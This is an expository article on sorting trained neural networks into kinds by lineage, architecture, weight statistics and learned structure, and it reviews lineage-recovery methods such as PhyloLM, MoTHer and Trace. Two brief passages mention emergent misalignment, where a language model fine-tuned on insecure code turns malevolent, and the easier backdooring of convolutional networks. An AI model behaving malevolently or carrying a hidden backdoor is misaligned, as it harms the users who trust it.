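# Sorting trained neural networks into kinds by their learned structure

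## What would make a group of trained networks a kind

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which training adjusts automatically until the program does some task well. Catalogues usually list trained networks by maker, by design, or by the earlier network each was developed from. Some researchers instead sort them by measuring what training has left inside them. It is an open question whether the groups they find correspond to anything beyond the measurements.

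Suppose we want to decide which two of three image classifiers belong together. Networks A and B have the same design and learned from the same photographs, but their training used different random seeds. Network C began as a copy of A and was then trained further on chest X-rays.

Sorting the networks by descent pairs A with C, while sorting them by what they do pairs A with B, since both label photographs. Sorting by design doesn't separate the three, because they all have the same one. Comparing the finished networks number by number will usually put C near A and B far from both, because further training tends to change the numbers only slightly. Comparing how the networks process images internally could pair A with either B or C, depending on the stage of processing and on whether the test images are photographs or X-rays. None of these groupings is mistaken, but some let a person predict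 more about the networks than others.

### Weights, activations and the stages of training

A network's *architecture* consists of its layers, the connections between them and the operations they perform, all of which its builders fix before training. The *weights*, which here include the added constants called biases, are the numbers that training adjusts. A unit, or neuron, computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Its output for a particular input is the neuron's *activation*.

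A network's weights are fixed once training ends, but its activations change with every input. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) describe this difference for the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. A text of 11 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes 11 passes through the same weights, and each pass produces its own activations. A *representation* is the pattern of activations at one layer across a set of inputs.

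A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices of a training run, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. The seed is the only thing the makers of A and B chose differently, and it is enough to give the two networks different weights. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* (2026) points out that two runs from different random starts may end in different local minima (settings of the weights that no small change improves), even when the two networks score about equally well.

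Developers of large models mostly train in stages. *Pretraining* is the long first stage, on broad data. LIMSWiki's *Large language model* describes the pretraining task for a language model as predicting the next word. *Fine-tuning* trains a network that already works for a shorter time, often to make it follow instructions and behave as an assistant. A pretrained network that serves as the starting point for others is a *base model*, so A is the base model of C.

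### One function, many sets of weights

Comparing weights directly runs into a difficulty that a network with two hidden neurons is large enough to show. (A hidden neuron sits between input and output.) Let the inputs x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let r(z) equal z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network computes

y = v₁ · r(x₁ + x₂ + b₁) + v₂ · r(x₁ + x₂ + b₂).

With b₁ = 0, b₂ = −1, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = −2, the network outputs 0 when both inputs are 0. It outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. When both are 1, the first neuron gives 2, the second gives 1, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0. The network therefore computes the logical function XOR (exclusive or).

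Exchanging the two neurons, each with its own weights, gives b₁ = −1, b₂ = 0, v₁ = −2, v₂ = 1. The sum has the same two terms in the opposite order, so the output is identical for every input. Yet the four numbers change from (0, −1, 1, −2) to (−1, 0, −2, 1), and the straight-line distance between the two lists is √20, or about 4.5. Being able to reorder hidden neurons, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes is called *permutation symmetry*. A layer of n neurons has n! orderings, or 3,628,800 for ten neurons.

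The symmetry inflates distances, and it also means that the average of two networks that compute the same function can compute a different one. Averaging the two versions of the XOR network weight by weight gives a network in which both biases and both output weights are −½. This network returns −½ where the right answer is 1, and −1½ where both inputs are 1 and the right answer is 0.

One way around the ordering problem is to use a statistic that doesn't change when the neurons are reordered. The weights between two layers form a matrix W, with one row for each receiving neuron. W turns the sphere of all inputs of length 1 into an ellipsoid, possibly a flattened one, and the *singular values* of W are the lengths of that ellipsoid's half-axes. They measure how strongly the layer stretches its input along each of its main directions. We can write W = UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections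 and Σ has the singular values on its diagonal. Reordering the receiving neurons multiplies W from the left by a permutation matrix P, which gives PW = (PU)ΣVᵀ. Since PU is still a rotation or reflection, Σ doesn't change. Reordering the neurons of the layer below shuffles the columns of W, and Σ stays the same for the same reason.

Sorting networks by singular values loses information. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* uses an architecture of this size, with two inputs, two hidden units and one output, to show that the choice of weights alone can make it compute AND, OR or XOR. In the network above, changing the output weights is enough: (1, −2) gives XOR, (1, −1) gives OR and (0, 1) gives AND. The first-layer matrix is the same in all three, a two-by-two block of ones with singular values 2 and 0, so sorting by those values would group three different logical functions together. A classification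 of real networks would use more than one layer of four numbers, but singular values leave out the directions of stretching for a matrix of any size, and a network's function depends on those directions.

### Four bases of classification

The ways of sorting A, B and C fall under four headings, which make quite different demands on whoever does the sorting.

| Basis | What one compares | What one needs | Closest pair among A, B and C |
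| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lineage | Which network came from which | Reliable records of training | A and C |
| Architecture | Layers, connections, operations | The configuration file or the code | None: all three are alike |
| Weights | The numbers themselves, or statistics such as singular values | The full weight file | Usually A and C by direct comparison; less certain by summary statistics |
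| Learned internal structure | Representations, or the algorithm the network runs | The weights, a set of inputs, and the means to record and alter activations | Varies with inputs and measure |

Architecture is the easiest criterion to establish, but it distinguishes networks the least. Lineage is also easy to establish when records exist, but the records are patchy because the names and descriptions people give the models they upload may not mention the base model. When a company lets customers query a model without releasing its weights, outsiders cannot examine the weights or the learned internal structure. Studies of structure therefore rely heavily on openly released networks, and their findings may not apply to other networks.

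Networks closely related by descent can also behave differently. Beckmann and Butlin review work on *emergent misalignment*, in which researchers fine-tune a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and the model then behaves malevolently across unrelated conversations. The fine-tuned model descends directly from its base model, but a user deciding whether to trust it would want the two in different groups.

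### Resemblance and descent in biology

Biologists argued over a version of this problem for decades. *Phenetics*, which Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath championed in the 1960s, groups organisms by overall similarity. Its practitioners measure as many traits as possible, combine them into one similarity score for each pair of organisms, and cluster the organisms by those scores. In *cladistics*, which goes back to Willi Hennig, a group must consist of an ancestor and all its descendants. The two methods can produce different groups. A crocodile looks more like a lizard than like a sparrow, but crocodiles and birds share a more recent common ancestor than either shares with lizards.

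Behind the dispute lies a distinction between two sources of resemblance. *Homology* is similarity that organisms inherit from a common ancestor. *Convergence* is similarity that arises separately, usually because different lineages faced the same problem; the wings of birds and the wings of insects are the standard case. *Measuring Neural Network Similarity* carries both terms over to artificial networks. It treats ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, two image networks that share a blueprint and differ in depth, as homologues. Its example of convergence is the pair formed by convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, and vision transformers, which reached image classification from a different design. (Whether capable networks converge in general is a much larger claim, and a contested one.)

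That usage needs care because the ancestry of ResNets is an ancestry of ideas. Two ResNets trained from separate random weights share a design but inherit nothing that training produced. The article calls its biological terms conceptual rather than literal because deep networks do not evolve by inheritance. That is right for architectures but not for trained networks such as C, which inherited all its starting weights from A in a literal sense.

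Phenetics also has an old weakness that carries over to networks, which is that the grouping depends on how one weights the similarities. The article proposes a total similarity score of α times structural similarity plus β times functional similarity plus γ times an interaction term, where "structural" refers to the computational graph and so to the architecture. A, B and C all have the same graph. If one scores function by output, A therefore pairs with B, even though C got its weights from A. If one adds a term for closeness of weights, the grouping will depend on the size of its coefficient, and nothing in the networks determines what that should be.

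In several respects the comparison with organisms fails outright. People can copy a network exactly, down to the last bit, and an ancestor remains available for use alongside its descendants. They can merge networks, for instance by averaging their weights, so that one network has two or more parents and the family tree acquires loops. Hybrid species and gene transfer between bacteria cause biologists similar trouble, though merging can be the routine product of a few lines of code. (The XOR example suggests why merging tends to work better between relatives: fine-tuned copies of one base model still have their neurons in corresponding positions.)

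In distillation, developers train one network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student inherits none of the teacher's weights and may have a different architecture, so its resemblance to the teacher is not homology in the sense that covers A and C. It is not convergence either, because the teacher caused the resemblance. A lineage record can include distillation as a separate type of link, but readers should not expect distillation to pass on the same properties as fine-tuning.

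### What counts as one network

Exact copying also raises the question of how many things there are to group, which has to be answered before any grouping. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) raises the same question about counting AI individuals, because systems that people can transmit, clone or fork are not tied to particular hardware, and one piece of hardware may run several models.

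Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue in *Counting (on) large language models* that much of the writing on language models presupposes an answer about the models' identity but lacks any framework for counting them. They propose four levels of analysis, based on an analogy with software and on ideas from social epistemology, the study of knowledge as something that people and institutions share. They expect practical consequences for research on the models, for the ethics of AI and for ordinary talk. Beckmann and Butlin summarize the paper as holding that one can count language models at different levels in different contexts.

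Philosophers have proposed several candidates for where a language model's mind would be, if it had one. Beckmann and Butlin describe David Chalmers's taxonomy, in which the *model* is the abstract function that an architecture and its weights define. A *physical instance* is a piece of hardware running the model for some period. A *virtual instance* is the model running in a single conversation, regardless of hardware. A *thread* is a chain of virtual instances that handle one conversation in succession, as happens when a service switches models midway.

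The model is the natural unit for sorting by structure. All faithful instances of A have the same weights, so they can't be told apart by measuring weights, and ten thousand downloads of A count as one observation. Chalmers rejects the model as a candidate for a mind partly because a single model behaves so differently from one context to the next. This variation also matters when classifying by activations, because the choice of inputs may decide the result. One model might even contain several groups. Beckmann and Butlin consider the possibility that a model has distinct regions of activation for distinct personas, each with its own stable dispositions, but they say the existence of such regions still needs to be confirmed.

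### From groups to kinds

Any measurement will produce groups, but philosophers reserve the term *natural kind* for groupings that are real rather than arbitrary. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts "water", "dog" and "hurricane" with "round and green things". Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls are all round and green but have nothing else in common. Learning that something is a dog, however, tells us a great deal about it beyond the features used to identify it. Despite the name, Khalidi notes, many philosophers count some kinds of artifact, such as hand axes and canoes, as natural kinds, so networks can qualify even though engineers build them.

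An older view gave each kind an essence, a set of properties that all members and only members have. Few scientific categories meet that standard. Richard Boyd's alternative is the *homeostatic property cluster*, a group of properties that tend to occur together because some causal mechanism keeps them together, although a given member may lack some of them. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, traces the underlying problem to John Locke, who held that sorting things into kinds was "the workmanship of the understanding". Boyd replies that if the sorting is arbitrary, nobody has a reason to generalize from the hidden structure of earlier samples of a kind to that of the next. People who classify things therefore have to investigate the world to find out which properties define a useful kind, because agreement alone cannot settle it.

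Boyd's account has critics. Hacking (1991), in *On Boyd*, welcomes the clusters but resists extending natural kinds to human beings. According to Boyd, his reason is that people change their behaviour in response to the categories others put them in. Something similar could happen with networks if developers began training new models to fit a popular category. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that the theory neglects many kinds that scientists recognize. Magnus (2014), in *NK≠HPC*, argues that being a property cluster is neither necessary nor sufficient for being a natural kind, and that clusters are better understood as what some natural kinds consist of. These objections concern the definition of a kind and do not undermine the requirement that a kind support inferences to new cases, which is enough to yield working conditions for trained networks.

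One condition is that the grouping is stable across seeds and inputs. It can apply to networks that nobody has trained yet only if it reappears when researchers train a new batch with new seeds. One recipe (the architecture, objective, data and optimizer together) might produce two sorts of network depending on the seed, and both could be kinds if both keep appearing in new batches. A grouping based on activations must also hold when the test inputs change, within the range of inputs it is claimed to cover.

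A group should also hold up under different measures of similarity. Khalidi describes a similar problem in psychology. If intelligence is defined as whatever an IQ test measures, the test cannot fail and the concept is empty, so researchers need an independent way to identify intelligence. A group of networks that appears under only one similarity score has the same problem. However, some disagreements between measures do not count against a group. Direct distance between weights changes when neurons are reordered, but singular values do not, so the two measures can conflict over a difference that has no effect on what the network computes. Researchers have to decide which differences matter before they compare the results, because otherwise they can explain away any conflict.

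The most important condition is that a grouping predicts properties that were not used to form it. Suppose someone sorts networks by the singular values of their weights. The sorting meets this condition if it also predicts, for example, which networks will fail on blurred images or respond well to fine-tuning, and the predictions hold for networks that were not used to draw the boundaries. Some predictions will succeed by chance, so a claim needs a null model, a calculation of how well a meaningless grouping would have done.

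These conditions permit more than one correct classification. Khalidi describes pluralists, who hold that the world contains a great many kinds, possibly more than human categories can capture. A and C might belong to one kind, useful for tracing an inherited flaw, and A and B to another, useful for predicting errors on photographs. Each grouping would still have to meet the conditions on its own evidence. A structural grouping must also predict more than lineage and architecture do, since these are often recorded before anyone examines the weights. For example, measuring C's weights would have to predict its failures better than knowing that C descends from A.

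## Families by descent and by design

Lineage can serve as a benchmark for other groupings only if someone has recorded it. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing trained networks, lack information about their heritage. Several research groups have therefore tried to infer descent from the networks' outputs or weights. Sorting architectures into families, meanwhile, involves a good deal of convention.

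### Lineage as a graph

A lineage record is a directed graph. Each node is one network with fixed weights, and an arrow runs from X to Y when somebody used X to make Y. A label marks each arrow as fine-tuning, merging or distillation. A network must exist before anyone can use it, so the arrows never form a loop.

If people only fine-tuned networks, each network would have at most one parent, and the graph would consist of separate trees, each rooted at a base model. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, examined two models that don't fit this structure. They made one by interpolating between the weights of two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for mathematics, that had gone through different kinds of further training. Two routes therefore lead from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the merged model, whereas a tree allows only one.

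The other is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its starting weights came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it was then trained on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The record therefore needs a fine-tuning arrow from the Qwen model and a distillation arrow from DeepSeek-R1. Deleting the distillation arrow would make the record a tree again, but anyone tracing the source of the model's reasoning style would then search the wrong branch.

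Most methods for reconstructing lineage still produce a tree, so they have to attach a merged model to a single parent or branch. The resulting tree doesn't show that the method forced this choice.

### Finding relatives from outputs

The least demanding way to look for related models is to send models the same prompts and compare the answers, which works even when the weights are secret. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) does this with a method from population genetics. Geneticists compare populations by how often each variant of a gene, or *allele*, occurs in them. PhyloLM treats each model as a population, each prompt as a gene, and the token a model produces next as an allele. A model can be treated as a population because sampling from it repeatedly gives a mixture of tokens in certain proportions.

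Yax and colleagues made their prompts by cutting off lines of mathematical text and computer code at a random point between the 20th and the 100th character. A useful prompt can be completed in different ways. Every model completes "May the force be with" the same way, so that prompt doesn't help distinguish related models from unrelated ones. The researchers used 128 prompts and sampled each model 32 times on each. When two models had different token vocabularies, they compared the first four characters of the continuations.

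The similarity of two models is

S = Σ p₁(a|g) · p₂(a|g) / √[Σ p₁(a|g)² · Σ p₂(a|g)²],

where p₁(a|g) is the share of the first model's samples on prompt g that gave token a, and each sum runs over all prompts and tokens. The distance is D = −ln S. This is Nei's genetic distance, a standard measure in population genetics. Two models with identical proportions have S = 1 and D = 0.

Suppose there is one prompt with two possible tokens. The first model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The numerator is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The sums of squares are 0.68 and 0.52, so the denominator, the square root of their product, is about 0.595. This makes S about 0.94 and D about 0.06. If we add a second prompt on which both models always produce the same token, each of the three sums grows by 1. S rises to about 0.98 and D falls to about 0.02, although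 we learn almost nothing from the new prompt. The scale of the distances therefore depends on the prompts, and a prompt counts for more when the models concentrate their probability on a few tokens than when they spread it over many.

The last step turns the table of distances into a tree by *neighbor joining*. The algorithm picks two models, links them to a new branching point, puts that point in their place and repeats until the tree is complete. It doesn't simply pick the closest pair, because a model that has changed a lot is far from everything, including its nearest relative. For n models it picks the pair i, j with the lowest value of

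(n − 2) · d(i, j) − R(i) − R(j),

where R(i) is the sum of the distances from i to all the others.

In a hypothetical set of four models, J and K are relatives, as are L and M, but K and M have both changed a great deal. The distances are 5 for J–K and L–M, 3 for J–L, 6 for J–M and K–L, and 9 for K–M. J and L are the closest pair, although they are not relatives. However, R is 14 each for J and L and 20 each for K and M, so the formula gives −24 for each pair of relatives and −22 for every other pair, and the algorithm joins the relatives.

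A tree made this way has no root, so it doesn't show which model came first. It also puts every model at the tip of a branch. That suits biology, where the common ancestor is usually extinct, but Mistral 7B is still available and appears as a tip alongside its descendants OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha. Yax and colleagues avoided this problem in one test. They started with nine Mistral-family models whose history was published, ran the method only on the five that had no descendants in the set, and got a tree with the right shape.

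Yax and colleagues then compared 111 open models and 45 closed ones. Only 14 of the closed models could be used to continue plain text. The rest are accessed through chat interfaces that add text to the prompt, so they drew a separate tree for those models. Among the plain-text models, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear clusters, but OPT, Pythia and Falcon models were mixed together. Yax and colleagues link this to training data, since the makers of OPT, Pythia and at least one Falcon model all used versions of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Similar outputs can therefore come from shared data as well as shared weights, and the distance does not distinguish between the two.

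Yax and colleagues also used the distances to predict how open models score on six benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and GSM8K (school maths problems). They tested the predictions on each family in turn, after fitting them on the other families. The correlation between predicted and actual scores averaged 0.68, so the predictions explained about half of the variance. Within single families it averaged 0.64, so the method does more than tell strong families from weak ones, though part of that correlation may reflect size, since the larger models in a family usually score higher. Both the distances and the benchmark scores describe outputs, so these results are not direct evidence about how the models work inside.

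Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, compare whole answers instead of opening characters. They gave 305 language models 600 questions from six benchmarks and encoded each answer with a separate network that assigns nearby vectors to sentences with similar meanings. They then joined each model's 600 vectors end to end and shortened the result by multiplying it by a matrix of random numbers, which with high probability keeps distances roughly intact. They call the short vector the model's DNA and compare models by the straight-line distance between their vectors.

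Wu and colleagues also built a tree by neighbor joining, and placed its root halfway along the longest path between two tips. The tree runs from older models such as Flan-T5, which have separate parts for reading the prompt and writing the answer, to Llama and Qwen, which use a single part for both. It also roughly follows release dates from 2023 to 2025, with Llama 3 after Llama 2. This order is not strictly a lineage, because Meta pretrained Llama 3 from scratch rather than from Llama 2. Placing the root at the midpoint also assumes that the branches changed at similar rates, but Wu and colleagues conclude from the branch lengths that Qwen and Gemma evolved faster than Llama.

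Wu and colleagues compared their method with PhyloLM on 83 pairs of models that Hugging Face lists as related and 83 random pairs that they treated as unrelated. They measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen related pair scores above a randomly chosen unrelated one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Their vectors scored between 0.98 and 0.99, depending on the network that encoded the answers, and PhyloLM's distances scored 0.79. The gap may overstate their method's advantage, because each test used only about 33 pairs and they fed PhyloLM's distances into a classifier of their own. A simpler baseline, which counted two models as related whenever the same organisation had released them, found only a third of the documented pairs.

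### Finding descent from weights

Related models are much easier to find with access to the weights, because a fine-tuned model stays close to its parent. If two children move equally far from their parent in unrelated directions, they end up √2 times as far from each other as from the parent, by Pythagoras's theorem. The same holds for a grandparent and a grandchild when each round of training moves the weights in a new direction. Linking each network to its nearest neighbor therefore tends to recover the links between parents and children.

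Horwitz and colleagues rely on this in their method, MoTHer. They measure the distance between two models as the straight-line distance between corresponding weight matrices, averaged over layers. In a family of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of links between two models in the family tree. They also fine-tuned one model three times with different seeds, and each copy was closer to the parent than to its siblings.

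Many people now fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weight matrices and learns a correction to each that acts in only a few directions. The number of directions is the correction's *rank*. To measure the distance between two such models, Horwitz and colleagues compute the rank of the difference between their matrices at each layer and take the highest value.

Distance is the same in both directions, so it doesn't show which of two models is the parent. To work that out, MoTHer uses *kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the weights' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3, and a few extreme weights raise it. Horwitz and colleagues found that kurtosis rises almost steadily while a network trains on broad data and falls almost steadily while it specialises in a narrow task. Of two related models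 that both come from specialised training, the one with the higher kurtosis is therefore more likely to be the parent. MoTHer adds a penalty to the distance for each parent-to-child arrow that contradicts this order, then finds the directed tree with the lowest total.

The test collection held over 500 models. The trees in its main sets started from five vision transformers with the same architecture but separate pretraining runs. Horwitz and colleagues counted an arrow as correct only if it joined the right pair in the right direction. Every arrow was correct for models fine-tuned with LoRA corrections of varying rank, and 94% were correct for models with ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy was about 90% when a tree mixed the two techniques. They also tested MoTHer on five public versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with a documented history. It made one mistake, placing version 1.4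 under version 1.3 when the two are siblings.

These results depend on information that a user may lack. MoTHer requires the user to specify whether each model came from broad or specialised training, and a wrong answer reverses the inferred link between parent and child. In the tests, it was also given the number of separate trees in the collection. It assigns each model at most one parent, and Horwitz and colleagues leave merged models to future work beyond a preliminary experiment. An earlier method, *Neural Lineage* by Yu and Wang (2024), picks a model's parent from a list of candidates. It uses gradients, which measure how a network responds to small changes, so it needs sample inputs and heavy computation, and it cannot establish the direction of a link.

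MoTHer compares matrices entry by entry, which requires models of the same shape. Chen and colleagues summarise each weight matrix W by a single number instead,

t(W) = √tr(WᵀW) = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + …),

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix and the σs are the singular values of W. The first-layer matrix of the XOR network, a two-by-two block of ones, has singular values 2 and 0, so t = 2. Squaring its four entries, adding them and taking the root gives 2 as well, and this agreement holds for any matrix. So t measures the overall size of the weights, and nobody needs to compute singular values to get it.

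A model's fingerprint is the sequence of t from the first layer to the last, with a separate sequence for each of seven types of matrix in a transformer. To compare two models of different depth, Chen and colleagues stretch the shorter sequences to the length of the longer ones. They then correlate the sequences for each type of matrix and average the results into a score called Trace, which they apply to models at three degrees of relatedness.

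| Relation | What the two models share | Pairs | Range of Trace scores | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent origin | No base model or training pipeline | 27 | 0.03 to 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Same series | Developer, design and training pipeline, but not size | 10 | 0.45 to 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Shared base | A base model | 20 | 0.997 to 1.000 | about 1.00 |

The scores separate the shared-base pairs from all the others, as do two older methods. They separate independent models from models of one series much less clearly. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B come from different companies and score 0.62, higher than six of the ten same-series pairs. Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B score only 0.45, and pairs of one Qwen2.5 and one Qwen3 model average 0.48. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the three relations as reference points on a continuous scale.

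The reported AUC for telling same-series pairs from independent ones is 0.850, against 0.655 for the better of the two older methods. That older method correlates the standard deviation of the weights from layer to layer, which is nearly proportional to t, so the improvement probably comes more from the choice of matrices and the alignment of layers than from anything specific to singular values.

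The study's more than 110 pairs include the 57 in the table and a second set in which Chen and colleagues added random noise to the weights. They describe the noise as small enough to preserve what the models do, and most scores barely changed. But the score for Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B fell from 0.62 to 0.03, and the score for Mistral 7B and its larger relative Mixtral fell from 0.87 to 0.43. A family resemblance that disappears while the models still behave the same is weak evidence that they belong to one kind. The listed scores for the unaltered pairs alone give an AUC of about 0.96, so the lower published figure seems to be at least partly due to the noisy copies.

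Trace is close to 1 for all shared-base pairs, so Chen and colleagues use a different score to compare close relatives. It takes the main directions of each weight matrix, which Trace ignores, and measures how well the worst-matching ones line up in the two models. The score was 0.976 between Llama 3.1 8B and a copy fine-tuned on 5,200 examples, and 0.889 for a copy fine-tuned on 52,000. But compressing Qwen2.5-7B by rounding its weights to four bits, with no new training task, lowered the score to 0.357, below the 0.401 between the distilled DeepSeek model and its Qwen base. A low score therefore shows that the weights have changed, but the cause may be compression rather than learning. The merged model scored 0.978 and 0.972 against its parents and 0.965 against the base. That is the expected order, but the differences are too small to identify the parents of an unknown merge with any confidence.

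### Finding direction without weights

Both of these scores are symmetric, like every output distance described so far, so none of them shows which of two models is the parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) infers the direction of descent from the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, which some services report even when the weights are secret. Fine-tuning a model on a set of examples raises the probabilities it assigns to them, and models later trained from it tend to keep some of that increase.

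For every ordered pair of models and every task, Ogawa and colleagues compute the gain δ, which is the rise in average log-probability from the first model to the second. A child should differ from its true parent by a gain on exactly one task. They therefore score each possible arrow by

s = δ₍₁₎ − max(δ₍₂₎, |δₘᵢₙ|),

where δ₍₁₎ is the largest gain on any task, δ₍₂₎ the second largest and δₘᵢₙ the lowest. Their method, TRACE-Edge (no relation of the Trace score), then selects the directed tree with the highest total.

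Suppose somebody fine-tunes a base model on maths, for a gain of 0.5 on maths, and then fine-tunes the resulting parent model on translation to produce a child, for a gain of 0.3 on translation. From parent to child the gains are 0 on maths and 0.3 on translation, so s = 0.3. From the base model straight to the child they are 0.5 and 0.3, so s = 0.2. From child to parent they are 0 and −0.3, so s = −0.3. The best tree correctly runs from base to parent to child. The formula can give the wrong tree when the gains are very unequal. If the gain on maths were 0.9, the arrow from the base straight to the child would score 0.6 and be chosen over the arrow from parent to child.

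Ogawa and colleagues tested the method on 25 trees of seven or nine models each. It found the right parent for 74% of the models when it used the original fine-tuning examples, and for 56% when it used other examples from the same sources. A baseline that links models by how often their outputs agree, and uses the known root to direct the links, reached 51%. Attaching every model directly to the base would have been right 32% of the time. For the trees built on Llama 3.1 8B, the method did worse than that when it lacked the original examples.

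The user must also know the base model, though Ogawa and colleagues offer a way to estimate it, and must have a complete list of the tasks. The set of models must include every intermediate one. When Ogawa and colleagues compared weights on the same trees, they recovered every link but not its direction. An outside investigator who cannot see the weights therefore loses a great deal of accuracy.

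### Architecture as a label

A model's architecture, like its parent, is chosen before training, but the model's configuration file may misstate it. *ShadowGenes* (Schulz and Evans, 2025) identifies the architecture from the *computational graph*, the network of elementary operations, such as multiplications and additions, that turns an input into an output. Many file formats store this graph with the model.

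ShadowGenes first translates a model's graph into a common format and discards constants. It then groups each run of operations without a fork or junction into a block, which leaves fewer objects to search. Deep networks repeat the same arrangement of blocks many times. A human expert examines a drawing of the graph and records an arrangement typical of a family as a signature. The signature lists the blocks, their connections and the minimum number of repetitions, and may include wildcards to allow small variations. To classify a new model, the program searches its graph for each signature.

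Schulz and Evans tested this on 1,483 models from a public collection divided into 104 families, 101 of which had a signature. The program identified about 96% of the models correctly, and when it named a family, it was right more than 99% of the time. It identified every model in most families, but only 8 of 15 in MNASNet, a family of image networks.

Part of this success came from correcting the labels. The collection had a class called ByobNet, short for "bring your own blocks", which contained ResNets, RegNets and GerNets. The ResNet signature matched the ResNets in this class, but the collection's labels made each match count as an error. Schulz and Evans relabelled the models by their file names, and accuracy improved greatly. The new labels are more sensible, but the labels used to measure accuracy are still conventions about names. Whether ByobNet is one family or several depends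 on whether shared code or repeated blocks define a family.

Hybrid designs cause the same problem. Inception-ResNet-v2 combines the parallel branches of the Inception networks with the shortcut connections of ResNet. It could count as an Inception network, a ResNet or something new, and it has its own family in the collection. In the test, ShadowGenes assigned each model to a single family, so it couldn't record mixed membership.

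A computational graph also contains no trace of where its parts came from. If two teams independently decide to add a block's input to its output, the same addition appears in both graphs, and a signature that includes it will match whether or not one team copied the other. In biological terms, a signature cannot separate homology from convergence. Schulz and Evans call their task "genealogy" and treat RoBERTa and DistilBERT as derivatives of the language model BERT. RoBERTa's developers reused BERT's design but trained it from new random weights, whereas DistilBERT also learned from BERT's outputs, so only DistilBERT has an arrow from BERT in a lineage graph.

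Horwitz and colleagues give a similar example from image models, where DINO, MAE and CLIP all use the ViT-B design although none descends from another. An architectural label can still be useful for prediction. Schulz and Evans cite their own earlier work, which found that convolutional networks were substantially easier to backdoor (train to have hidden misbehaviour that a trigger sets off) than vision transformers. It is harder to establish whether architecture also predicts the representations a network learns.

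### Common origin and common mechanism

Methods for finding descent and design are both scored against records, either of who trained each model and from what, or of which design it uses. A high score shows that some measurable feature tracks the record, but not that the feature matters to how the network works.

A good marker of lineage has to be recognisable in every descendant, so it must be something that further training doesn't change. Trace stays close to 1 for models that share a base, whatever they have learned since leaving it, so it contains almost no information about what fine-tuning changed. A model that becomes malevolent after fine-tuning on insecure code would very probably still match its harmless parent on this measure.

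Wu and colleagues found similar evidence in outputs. When they replaced their 600 questions with strings of 100 random words, such as "disdain chapel intention gymnast activation", they identified relatives from the models' answers slightly more accurately, getting 95% of pairs right instead of 92%. The similarity between relatives therefore did not depend on sensible questions. Relatives may share a way of solving problems that affects even their responses to nonsense, but shared habits of phrasing would produce the same result.

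To find out whether related networks share mechanisms, researchers would have to locate the components that perform a task in one network, disrupt the matching components in its relatives, and check whether performance on that task drops. They would need to run the same test on unrelated networks that perform the task equally well, since the task alone might force a particular solution. Twenty fine-tuned copies of one base model that all passed the test would provide little more evidence than a single copy, because they all started from the same weights.

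## Classes read from the statistics of weights

Markers of lineage show little of what later training did, so researchers who want to sort networks by what they learned need to measure properties that training changes. Some of these can be computed directly from the weight file, without running the network or having to agree on test inputs.

Weight statistics still have to account for permutation symmetry, or two copies of one network that differ only in the order of their neurons could be put in different classes. The mean, variance and percentiles of a layer's weights, like singular values, don't depend on that order.

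### Recovering the recipe

Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues, in *Classifying the Classifier* (2020), asked how many of a network's training settings they could recover from its weights. They trained about 16,000 small image classifiers, with 20,000 to 390,000 weights each, and saved each one at 20 points during training. The resulting 320,000 snapshots are public as the neural weight space dataset. Each training run used a random combination of settings, including one of five image datasets, three optimizers, four activation functions (the nonlinear step in each neuron) and four ways of setting the initial weights. About 3,000 networks shared one architecture, and the other 13,000 varied in depth, width and filter size.

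Eilertsen and colleagues then trained *meta-classifiers*, which take a network's weights as input and predict one of its settings. They discarded networks that had failed to learn and compared two kinds of meta-classifier on the networks with the shared architecture. A deep one took all 92,868 weights as one long list. A linear one took only the mean, variance, skewness and five percentiles of the weights, and the same eight statistics for the differences between neighboring weights in the list. Computing these separately for each layer and type of weight gave 480 numbers per network.

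The deep meta-classifier predicted the dataset, the optimizer, the activation function, the initialization and the use of image augmentation with fairly high accuracy. It did poorly only on batch size, the number of examples per training step. The linear one came close to it on dataset, optimizer and activation function. For the dataset, the most useful numbers were the extreme percentiles of the differences in the first layer's filters. Those filters pick out edges, so the sharpness of their weights reflects the training images. (Reordering the filters changes these differences slightly, but only where one filter ends and the next begins.)

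In a harder test, the meta-classifiers received 5,000 consecutive weights from a network of any architecture, about 5% of the total on average. Initialization was now the easiest of these settings to recover, and the dataset was generally harder to recover than the initialization, activation function or optimizer. Because the initialization is fixed before training, a class based on traces of the starting weights does not group networks by learned structure.

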